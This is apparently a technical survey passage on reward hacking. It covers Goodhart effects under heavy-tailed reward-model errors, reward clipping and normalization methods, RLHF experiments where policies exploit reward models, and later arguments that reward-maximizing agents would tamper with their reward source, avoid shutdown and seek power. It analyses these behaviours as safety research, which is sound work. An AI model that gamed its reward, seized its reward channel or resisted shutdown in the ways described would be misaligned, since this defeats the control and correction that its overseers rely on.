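| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00000001 | 0.0000002 |

For a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, raising the mean by 10 costs 50 nats, about 330,000 times as much as the middle row. The proof by Aouad and colleagues shows where this number comes from. For any two distributions P and Q and any s > 0,

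E_P[X] ≤ ( KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(sX)] ) / s

If X is normally distributed under Q with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals s²σ²/2. With the best choice of s, the maximum gain for a KL divergence of K is σ√(2K). When σ is 1, a gain of 10 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 50, and shifting the whole bell curve up by 10 produces a divergence of exactly 50.

The same inequality explains Theorem 2. If a distribution is light-tailed, the average of exp(sX) is finite for some s > 0, so a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean. The gain in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If an error is confined to a range of width W, the normal formula with σ = W/2 limits the gain. For an error between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the mean by less than 0.01. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(sX) is infinite for every s > 0,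 so the inequality gives no limit on the mean.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. It assumes that each action adds a token to the text and that the return depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. If the starting model's returns are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and ε, some policy has an average return above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof reweights finished responses as before, then derives the next-token probabilities that produce the new mixture. None of these three theorems requires X and V to be independent.

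Kwa and colleagues combine Theorems 2 and 3 to describe "catastrophic Goodhart". Suppose V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed. The average U can then grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero (Theorem 3), so any gain in the average V also goes to zero (Theorem 2). The policy in the middle row of the table gives ordinary responses 99,999 times out of 100,000, so an engineer who read 10,000 of its responses would have a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization doesn't improve the average true reward over the starting model's. The rare responses may be dangerous or merely nonsense, depending on the case.

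If a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, no policy is optimal under a KL penalty, however large β is. For any M, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL penalty close to zero, so the penalized objective has no upper limit. The normalizing constant Z is also infinite, so the reweighted solution does not exist.

A real language model's rewards are always bounded, so they cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Capping errors at ten million would not prevent the result in the middle row of the table, which requires errors of only a million or slightly more.

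### What light tails guarantee

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the penalty works. If V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the average V under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that V and X must also be independent, though they do not include this condition in the formal statement.

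Independence helps because the weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and the error X are independent, the factor exp(X/β) changes only the distribution of X, so the average V rises as much as it would with a perfect proxy and the same β. If both are normal with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.5, the averages of V and X each rise by 2, with a total KL divergence of 4 nats. If the standard deviation of X is 3 instead, the average X rises by 18 and the average V still rises by 2, but the same improvement in V now comes with a total KL divergence of 20 nats.

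The result also requires Z to be finite for every β, and this fails for some light-tailed rewards. For example, if U exceeds t with probability e^(−t), Z is infinite whenever β ≤ 1, so there is no optimal policy to follow as β approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses with U above a threshold t and lets t grow. Both of their theorems about it assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean:

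- Theorem 5 assumes that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and that V's tail is thinner than X's by a factor that grows faster than t. The average V among the selected responses then returns to its average before selection.
- Theorem 6 assumes that X's tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, and that V has no upper limit. The average V among the selected responses then grows without limit.

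The opening example with an error probability of 1/t² satisfies the conditions of Theorem 5, and the example with two normal distributions satisfies those of Theorem 6. So the failure is not specific to KL divergence.

### The tails of real reward models

Nobody can measure the error directly, because that would require knowing the true reward. Kwa and colleagues instead examined the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Light-tailed scores (U) suggest that the error (X) is also light-tailed, although heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel.

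The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, but an outlier made it unclear whether Starling's were. The researchers also used Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores for these looked approximately normal. The researchers consider this test more relevant because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random text.

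Because samples of this size rarely include the most extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also used an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's own output averaged 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it for 1 percent of responses would produce a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only 0.02. With the same divergence, the average of a normally distributed score can rise by about five standard deviations.

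The search found no way to get a high reward with a small KL divergence, but it covered few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The low probability of the sequence it found would not be enough protection if rewards could be much larger. If that sequence had a reward of a million, using it once in 100,000 responses would have raised the average reward by 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats.

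Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy, under a KL penalty, to exploit weaknesses in a newer model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution. The exploited model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So light-tailed rewards on sampled text are weak evidence about the rewards on text that an optimizer will find.

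### When errors depend on the true reward

Theorems 4 to 6 need independence, which is doubtful for real reward models. If annotators favor confident answers, for example, the error will tend to be large where an answer is confidently wrong. Kwa and colleagues regard such dependence as the likely reason why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, even though the reward models that they themselves measured looked light-tailed. (They also mention the possibility that the models in the earlier study had heavy-tailed errors.)

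An error that averages zero at every level of true reward can still break Theorem 6. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high values of U then come almost entirely from the middle range, where the error can be large, so the average V never rises much above 1 however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is 1, because within the middle range a higher V makes a high total much more likely.)

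Dependence between the error and the true reward is not always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider a true reward and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated, where the true reward varies more than the error. The average true reward V among responses with a score U above u then grows in proportion to u, so this model cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. That would require a relationship between error and true reward that changes at high scores.

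They also give an example in which dependence between the error and V makes the outcome worse. V follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when V is small. As selection on U becomes stricter, the average V falls towards zero, the lowest value V can take. If the error were independent of V, the average would only have returned to its value before selection.

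### Whether training finds the bad policies

The theorems about heavy tails prove that certain policies exist, but training may never sample the extreme rewards that would lead to them. In the middle row of the table, a billion samples from the starting model have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including an error above a million. Training could still reach such a policy gradually if less extreme versions of the same mistake are common and score well.

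Kwa and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-reward policies, and that the outcome of penalized training depends on its dynamics. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case V could grow too.

They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to keep it near a target. In a toy model, the policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error and the size of that error. Under a cap, the policy can exploit larger errors only if it does so less often or lowers the quality of its other responses. Once the average proxy reward is very high, lowering quality reduces it by comparatively little, so they expect the policy to give up quality.

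Zhang and colleagues tested whether training can run into this problem. They took a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model and raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the responses but makes the tails much heavier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards with a KL penalty for up to 1,500 steps. The proxy score generally kept rising as KL divergence grew, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They attribute this to occasional extreme rewards that dominate the gradient estimate. The experiment shows that ordinary policy-gradient training can fail in this way when the reward has a heavy tail, but the researchers made the tail heavy themselves.

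In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence made the stronger model's score much more stable. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average, under the new policy, of the ratio between new and old probabilities. In the middle row of the table, this ratio is ten million for the extreme errors, so the Rényi divergence is about 4.6 nats, while the KL divergence is only 0.00015. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for tails that fall roughly like exp(−x^θ) with θ > 0. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t².

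### Weak and strong Goodhart regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify the outcomes by looking at the options with the highest proxy scores and asking whether, within this group, the proxy still correlates with the true reward. In the weak regime, the correlation goes to zero, so further optimization is useless. In the strong regime, the correlation becomes negative, so further optimization is harmful. For independent errors, their results depend on the tails:

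| True reward V | Error X | Result of ever stricter selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Average V levels off and the correlation is zero |
| Normal | Normal | Average V keeps rising while the correlation falls to zero very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Average V rises and then falls back to its original level |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation tends to 1 |
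| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

(Majka and El-Mhamdi call the second row "benign" and reserve "strong" for cases in which the true reward falls to its minimum.)

A proxy that initially correlates strongly with the true reward can still mislead when it is used to select options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, if the error is thick-tailed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may mislead someone who selects less than about the top half of the options. They put the correlation needed to select the top 1 percent safely at 0.99995.

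El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system. The designers' measure underestimates how strongly the content a user has seen changes the user's preferences. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that does best on the goal scores 56,539 on it, but the algorithm that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal. They also prove that the average true reward can fall without limit if the error's tail is thickest where the true reward is worst, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward.

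In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these results that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, so nobody can determine the error's tail or know in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. A proxy also leaves out many aspects of human preferences, and the error can grow along any of them. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

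Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions. Not knowing how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the measured scores on ordinary text suggest that it is not. Their argument is stronger as a case for caution, because a developer who cannot rule out the strong regime has a reason to stop before the proxy score levels off. But the developer cannot work out when to stop from either the theorems or the proxy score. In the laboratory, researchers find the peak by watching the gold score, and they have no such curve for the true reward.

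## Bounding the reward during training

A developer who cannot tell when to stop training can instead limit the reward for extreme scores. The simplest method is clipping, which replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling and every reward below a floor with the floor. For example, option A gives a reward of 1 for certain, while option B gives 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. B's expected reward is 10, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes B. If the developer clips rewards at 1, B's expected reward falls to 0.1 and the agent takes A. The choice switches at a ceiling of 10, where B's expected reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as A's.

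Developers also rescale rewards, compress them, or compare them with one another. Some of these methods change which policy is best, as clipping does here, while others only make learning more stable.

### Clipping in Atari games

Clipping became common as a way to use one learning rate for many tasks. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on a large set of Atari 2600 games. The highest possible return across these games ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The size of DQN's updates depends on the size of the rewards, so Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

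Clipping rewards to the range [−1, 1] has no effect in Pong, where no reward falls outside it. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping each is worth 1. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all non-zero rewards are larger than one, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it is rewarded, regardless of the amounts. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes every policy that knocks down at least one pin optimal.

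Training on clipped rewards sometimes leads to a higher unclipped score. In the game Time Pilot, an agent trained without clipping learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent trained with clipping ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this is partly due to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents disregard rewards more than about a dozen seconds ahead.

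### Adaptive normalization

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a replacement for clipping called Pop-Art, which rescales the targets, the numbers that the network learns to predict. In DQN, each target Y is a reward plus a discounted estimate of future rewards. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. To recover a value on the original scale, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the recovered values stay the same.

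The agent compares actions by these recovered values, so a ghost is still worth 64 pellets and the best policy does not change. The size of the learning targets is nevertheless bounded, because Pop-Art updates μ and σ before it uses them. Suppose the running mean is 0 and each new target has weight β in the running averages. After a target Y arrives, the mean is βY, which leaves Y at a distance of (1 − β)|Y| from it. The standard deviation is now at least √(β(1 − β)) × |Y|. Dividing the distance by this number shows that the normalized target cannot exceed

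√((1 − β)/β)

in size, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001, however large Y is.

In a small test, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to output whole numbers up to 1,023 but gave it a target of 65,535 once in every 1,000 examples. Without normalization, the best learning rate was ten times smaller than with it, and the network learned little between the large targets. They then replaced clipping with Pop-Art on 57 Atari games. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of them, with a median difference of 0.4 percent. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts.

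Dividing all rewards by the same number can still change the best policy if the objective contains another term. If the reward shrinks by a factor of ten and the KL penalty stays the same, the penalty has ten times as much weight relative to the reward. The same is true of an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting more randomly so that it keeps exploring. To make one entropy bonus suit all tasks, the DreamerV3 algorithm from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) divides returns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns whenever that gap exceeds 1. This doesn't bound the return, because an outcome that occurs once in a million runs hardly moves either percentile, and its return can still be enormous after the division.

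### Compressing values

Pohlen and colleagues kept the original rewards and compressed the values that the network learns, using the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The compression turns 1 into about 0.42, 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. To form a learning target, the algorithm takes the network's estimate for the next state, undoes the compression, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result.

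Pohlen and colleagues proved that this preserves the best policy if the task involves no chance, or if h only multiplies by a positive constant. Otherwise the network learns the average of the compressed values, which differs from the compressed average. In the opening example, A's compressed value is 0.42 and B's is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent still takes B. But if the chance of 100 were 0.03, B's compressed value would be only 0.30, and the agent would take A even though B's expected reward, 3, would be higher.

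DreamerV3 uses a stronger compression called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

It turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.6. If a network averaged these compressed values, it would give B only 0.46, and the agent would choose A. DreamerV3 avoids this problem in its critic, a network that estimates the expected return from each situation. The critic assigns probabilities to a set of bins spaced exponentially from about −485 million to 485 million. A return between two bins counts partly towards each. For example, with bins at 5 and 10, a return of 7 counts as 0.6 of the lower bin and 0.4 of the upper, which averages to 7.

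The critic's estimate is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities. For option B this is 10, so an accurate critic still ranks B above A. The training loss depends on the bins' probabilities, not their positions, and Hafner and colleagues note that this keeps the size of the updates from depending on the size of the returns. The method therefore stabilizes learning without changing the best policy, as long as returns stay within the range of the bins.

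Sullivan and colleagues tried DreamerV3's techniques in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that uses a critic's estimates as a baseline and discourages large policy changes in each update. On Atari games without reward clipping, the techniques recovered most of PPO's performance with clipping, and symlog made the largest difference. When rewards were clipped, the techniques brought no general improvement. They slightly reduced performance on control tasks whose returns already lie between 0 and 1,000. Sullivan and colleagues call clipping a simple and strong baseline.

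### Group normalization in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training language models on mathematics, has no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of G responses and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This number replaces the return in the policy-gradient update. The subtracted mean serves as a baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, because the standard deviation differs between groups.

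With pass-or-fail rewards, the expected reward on a prompt is the success rate p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, for large groups, GRPO instead maximizes an increasing function of p, which is proportional to

2 arcsin √p

On any single prompt, the same policy is therefore best under both objectives. But an update that helps on one prompt and hurts on another can raise one objective and lower the other. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 50 to 60 percent and lowers it on another from 5 percent to zero. The average success rate rises, but the arcsine objective falls, because it gains 0.20 on the first prompt and loses 0.45 on the second.

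The function is steepest near 0 and 1, so a small improvement at a success rate of 1 or 99 percent counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50 percent. Lambert lists this uneven weighting among GRPO's biases. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the variant Dr. GRPO removes it by leaving out the division, so that improvements of the same size count equally at any success rate.

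With other rewards, the division also limits the influence of an extreme score. If one response in a group of G responses scores a billion and the others score zero, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 2.6 for a group of eight, the same as if it had scored 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

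This can reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose a policy selects B so rarely that a group of eight almost never contains it twice. B's advantage is then +2.6 when its reward is 100 and −2.6 when its reward is 0. The second case is nine times as common, so on average training makes B even rarer. Without the division, B's average advantage would be positive. The bound depends on the group, so the effect also depends on how often the policy already selects each option.

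### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound a reward model's scores in order to reduce reward hacking. They propose two principles. The reward used in training should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes the policy's response, with score r, and M responses that the starting model gives to the same prompt, with scores r_ref. It then computes

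reward = average over the M reference responses of 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to a reference response. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 1,000 higher gets almost exactly 1. The curve is steepest where training begins, because the policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the references.

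PAR never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so without a KL penalty, the ideal policy would still give the highest-scoring response every time. But PAR changes how gains on different prompts compare. Suppose one style of answer scores 1 above the reference on every prompt, and another scores 100 above it on a tenth of prompts and equals it on the rest. The second style has the higher average raw gain (10 versus 1), but the first has the higher average PAR reward (0.73 versus 0.55).

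The sigmoid also has to act on each score before averaging. Suppose heavy-tailed errors let a policy raise its average score from 0 to 10 with one response in 100,000. A sigmoid applied to the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.99995. A sigmoid applied to each score gives that rare response at most 1, which adds less than 0.00001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues argue that if a bounded function acts on the average, near-optimal policies under a KL penalty barely improve true reward.

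Fu and colleagues support their first principle with a bound on how much returns can vary. If every reward in a run lies between −1 and 1, discounting limits the size of the return to 1/(1 − γ). The variance of a quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so

Var(G) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

They argue that a smaller variance makes the critic's task easier, and that a poor critic produces erratic policy updates. But with their discount factor of 0.999, their bound on the variance is a million, which allows a standard deviation of 1,000. A tighter bound is possible because PAR gives only one reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of each response. The return's standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 0.5, excluding the KL penalty, which they apply at every token.

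### The experiment with Gemma2-2B

For their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and UltraFeedback Binarized, a data set of compared responses. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses. They also trained a reward model on the comparisons, and it agreed with about 70 percent of the held-out comparisons. They then ran PPO for one pass through about 33,000 training examples, using a different version of the reward in each run.

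Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared each trained policy's responses with those of the supervised starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. On MT-Bench, it scored conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
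| None (the starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score standardized by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Score clipped at running mean ± one deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained on unshaped scores lost almost every comparison, although its proxy reward kept rising. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote a nearly meaningless string of technical and celestial phrases, including "enchanting architectural mosaics". Methods that changed the reward model itself had mixed results: averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7 percent, and two others had win rates of zero.

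Fu and colleagues tested each principle separately. Capping the unshaped score at a fixed value reduced reward hacking, as did a stronger KL penalty. To test the shape of the curve, they used a sigmoid that is almost flat at the start and rises steeply around a score of 3 above the reference. The policy learned more slowly at first and hacked the reward later, even though this reward has the same bounds as PAR. When they extended training to a second pass, PAR's win rate stayed high, while the win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model declined.

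The reward model's preferences agreed fairly well with the judge's verdicts up to a preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference. Beyond that, a higher score was a poor indicator of quality. Under PAR, a response can gain at most another 0.2 in reward above 0.8, however high its score.

That remaining 0.2 can still outweigh a weak KL penalty. The main experiment used a penalty coefficient of 0.005, so an ideal maximizer would accept up to 40 nats of divergence to gain it. PAR's stability therefore probably comes more from how training proceeds than from the optimum being safe. Fu and colleagues say that PAR improves the best checkpoint only a little. They see its main benefit as keeping the policy good for longer, which makes it less critical when training stops. In their experiments, the reward curve levels off during this period, so a developer can use the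 plateau as a signal to stop.

### Why moving limits may fail

Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running mean limits the reward at every moment, but it did no better than the unshaped score, probably because the limits move with the scores. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. If the policy finds a trick that scores 2, the reward is clipped to 1, which is still more than an ordinary response gets. As the policy uses the trick more often, the mean rises towards 2 and the ceiling rises with it. A worse trick that scores 3 can then get a higher reward than the first one did, and the ceiling can keep rising this way, in small steps, without limit.

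Standardizing the score with a running mean and standard deviation has the same weakness, and it also failed. Both methods also keep changing the reward for the same response, so the values the critic has to learn keep shifting. Fu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

Min-max scaling did much better, although its limits also move. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range between the lowest and highest scores, which can only grow. If the range widens from 10 to 20, each extra point of score adds 0.05 to the reward instead of 0.1, while the KL penalty stays the same. The incentive to raise the score therefore weakens as higher scores appear during training. Moving clips do not ensure this. The decline in the second pass suggests that the protection does not last.

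### The critic's part in the failure

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second data set, with four base models and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. Under PPO with unshaped scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate eventually fell to zero, and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. Both remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward.

The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Gemma2-2B remained stable with or without PAR. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with unshaped scores and ended near 62 percent with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without PAR, at 84 percent compared with 81 percent. Under A2C, which, unlike GRPO, uses a critic, Gemma2-2B collapsed on unshaped scores and ended at 40 percent, compared with about 74 percent with PAR.

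Fu and colleagues conclude that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilizing the critic. An unstable critic would explain the sudden collapses, in which even the proxy reward fell. It does not explain the decline of Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, which has no critic. The proxy reward kept rising during that decline, so it looks like ordinary reward hacking.

The comparison also changes more than the critic. With groups of five, GRPO's normalization already limits every advantage to a magnitude of 2, so unshaped scores are less dangerous. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, the normalization can also undo PAR's leveling off. Suppose five responses score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 above a reference. Their PAR rewards all lie between 0.997 and 1, and the best exceeds the average by only 0.0007. After the division, its advantage is 0.81, compared with 1.41 for the unshaped scores. An experiment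 that removed the critic but kept the scale of the rewards would separate these effects.

### Errors and real extremes

A bound changes the preferences that a reward expresses, and whether this helps depends on whether the extreme scores are mistakes. In the choice between A and B, suppose that a score of 100 is an error with probability e, and that the outcome is worthless when it is. B's true expected reward is then 10 × (1 − e). If e is above 0.9, clipping at 1 makes the agent choose A, which is the better option. If e is 0.5, B is worth 5, and the agent loses an average of 4 per choice because of the clipping.

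Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, but once a gain or loss passes the clipping limit, making it larger doesn't change the agent's reward. Suppose a strategy earns $1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $1 million on the other, for an average loss of about $9,000 a day. If the developer counts profits in thousands of dollars and clips them to the range from −1 to 1, the strategy's average reward is 0.98, close to the maximum.

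If a designer capped only the gains, the agent would reject this strategy but still undervalue rare, large profits. The case for a cap is stronger for a reward model, because its high scores are only predictions of what people prefer. Fu and colleagues could check those predictions against a judge and see where they stopped being reliable. A trading profit needs no such check if the accounts are correct, and clipping it would discard information about which strategy is better.

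## What a bound on reward does not prevent

An agent with a capped reward gains nothing from scores above the cap, but it can still gain by raising its chance of reaching the cap. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.999 has a higher expected reward than one that succeeds with probability 0.99. The better plan might involve buying spare computers, making backup copies of the agent or keeping people away from its off switch. An ideal maximizer would do all of this for the extra 0.009 unless something in the reward penalized it.

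The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. Once it has made them it has no use for more, but a reasonable agent never becomes completely certain that it has reached its goal, because it might have miscounted. Counting again or building better counting instruments makes success slightly more probable. The AI has no other use for the materials and energy, so it has no reason to stop.

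A cap does limit which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent already succeeds 99 percent of the time, and trying to seize more resources would either raise this to 99.9 percent or get it shut down with a reward of 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if it works with probability above 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1 percent. If the reward were unbounded, a large enough reward would justify an attempt that almost always fails. For an agent that succeeds only half of the time, the threshold falls to about 50 percent because it has less reward to lose. A cap therefore discourages attempts that are unlikely to work, especially by an agent that is already doing well, but it does not discourage an attempt that is nearly certain to work.

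### Control over the source of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would take control of whatever delivers its reward. A summary for general readers in The Conversation starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

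So far, every reward has equaled both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent's data support two hypotheses about future rewards equally well. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, and the agent learns that its reward depends only on what the camera sees. Its best plan is then to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible, whatever happens to the rest of the world. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

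The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent is good at forming hypotheses about how its actions affect its rewards.
- Its initial beliefs do not strongly favor the box over the camera.
- It plans rationally, so it tests the hypotheses if a test risks little reward.
- Such a test is in fact cheap.
- It is possible for an agent to gain that much power.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

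Better rewards would not remove the ambiguity, because the box and the camera agree until someone makes them differ. Designers would have to give the agent a strong initial preference for the box. It is easier to dispute the assumption that the agent would sacrifice little reward by running the test. If the operators would switch the agent off for covering the camera, the test puts all of its future reward at risk. But an agent that could read a description of its own hardware might not need the test.

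The conclusion about energy also depends on a long horizon and on the reward not penalizing energy use. Suppose the agent receives 1 per step while the camera works, the discount factor is 0.99, and the camera fails for good with probability h after each step. The expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − h)), which is about 91 for h = 0.001 and 99 for h = 0.0001. Removing the remaining risk would add less than 1. If the reward included a fixed penalty for each unit of energy used, further protection would at some point lower the expected return. However, the agent would then also have a reason to control the energy meter.

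A more basic objection is that training might not produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward. The researchers writing in The Conversation present their conclusion as conditional on their assumptions. They ask engineers to look for designs that violate those assumptions and suggest that governments could perhaps ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans.

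### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) reaches a related conclusion by counting reward functions. Its tasks have finitely many states, and each reward function gives every state a finite number, so every reward in the theorems is bounded. It defines a state's power, roughly, as the highest return an agent can achieve from that state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. This definition assumes that the distribution has a bounded range. One of the paper's standard examples draws each state's reward uniformly from 0 to 1.

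A small example shows the idea behind the theorems. An agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and end up in state A, B or C, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. If any four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the assignments, so staying on is optimal in the other three quarters. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on is optimal in 99 percent of the assignments. Only the order of the rewards matters, so these fractions are the same whether the rewards lie between 0 and 1 or between 0 and a billion.

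"Most reward functions" in this result therefore means most ways of assigning rewards to states. Designers do not assign rewards at random, and they can give shutdown the highest reward. The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training may not reach. They show that a bound on reward does not remove the advantage of keeping options open, but not how often a real training process would produce an agent that exploits that advantage.

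### A proxy that pays for the means

Small errors in a bounded reward can also have large effects. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxy rewards that treat a step towards a goal as valuable in itself. Their example has a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1 and a goal state with a large reward M. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to reach the intermediate state, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. In the intermediate state, it can stay or move directly to the goal, from which it returns to the common state.

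With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, for an agent that reaches the intermediate state and stays there forever.

Now let a proxy pay 1 at the intermediate state and agree with the true reward everywhere else.

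| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always move on | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |
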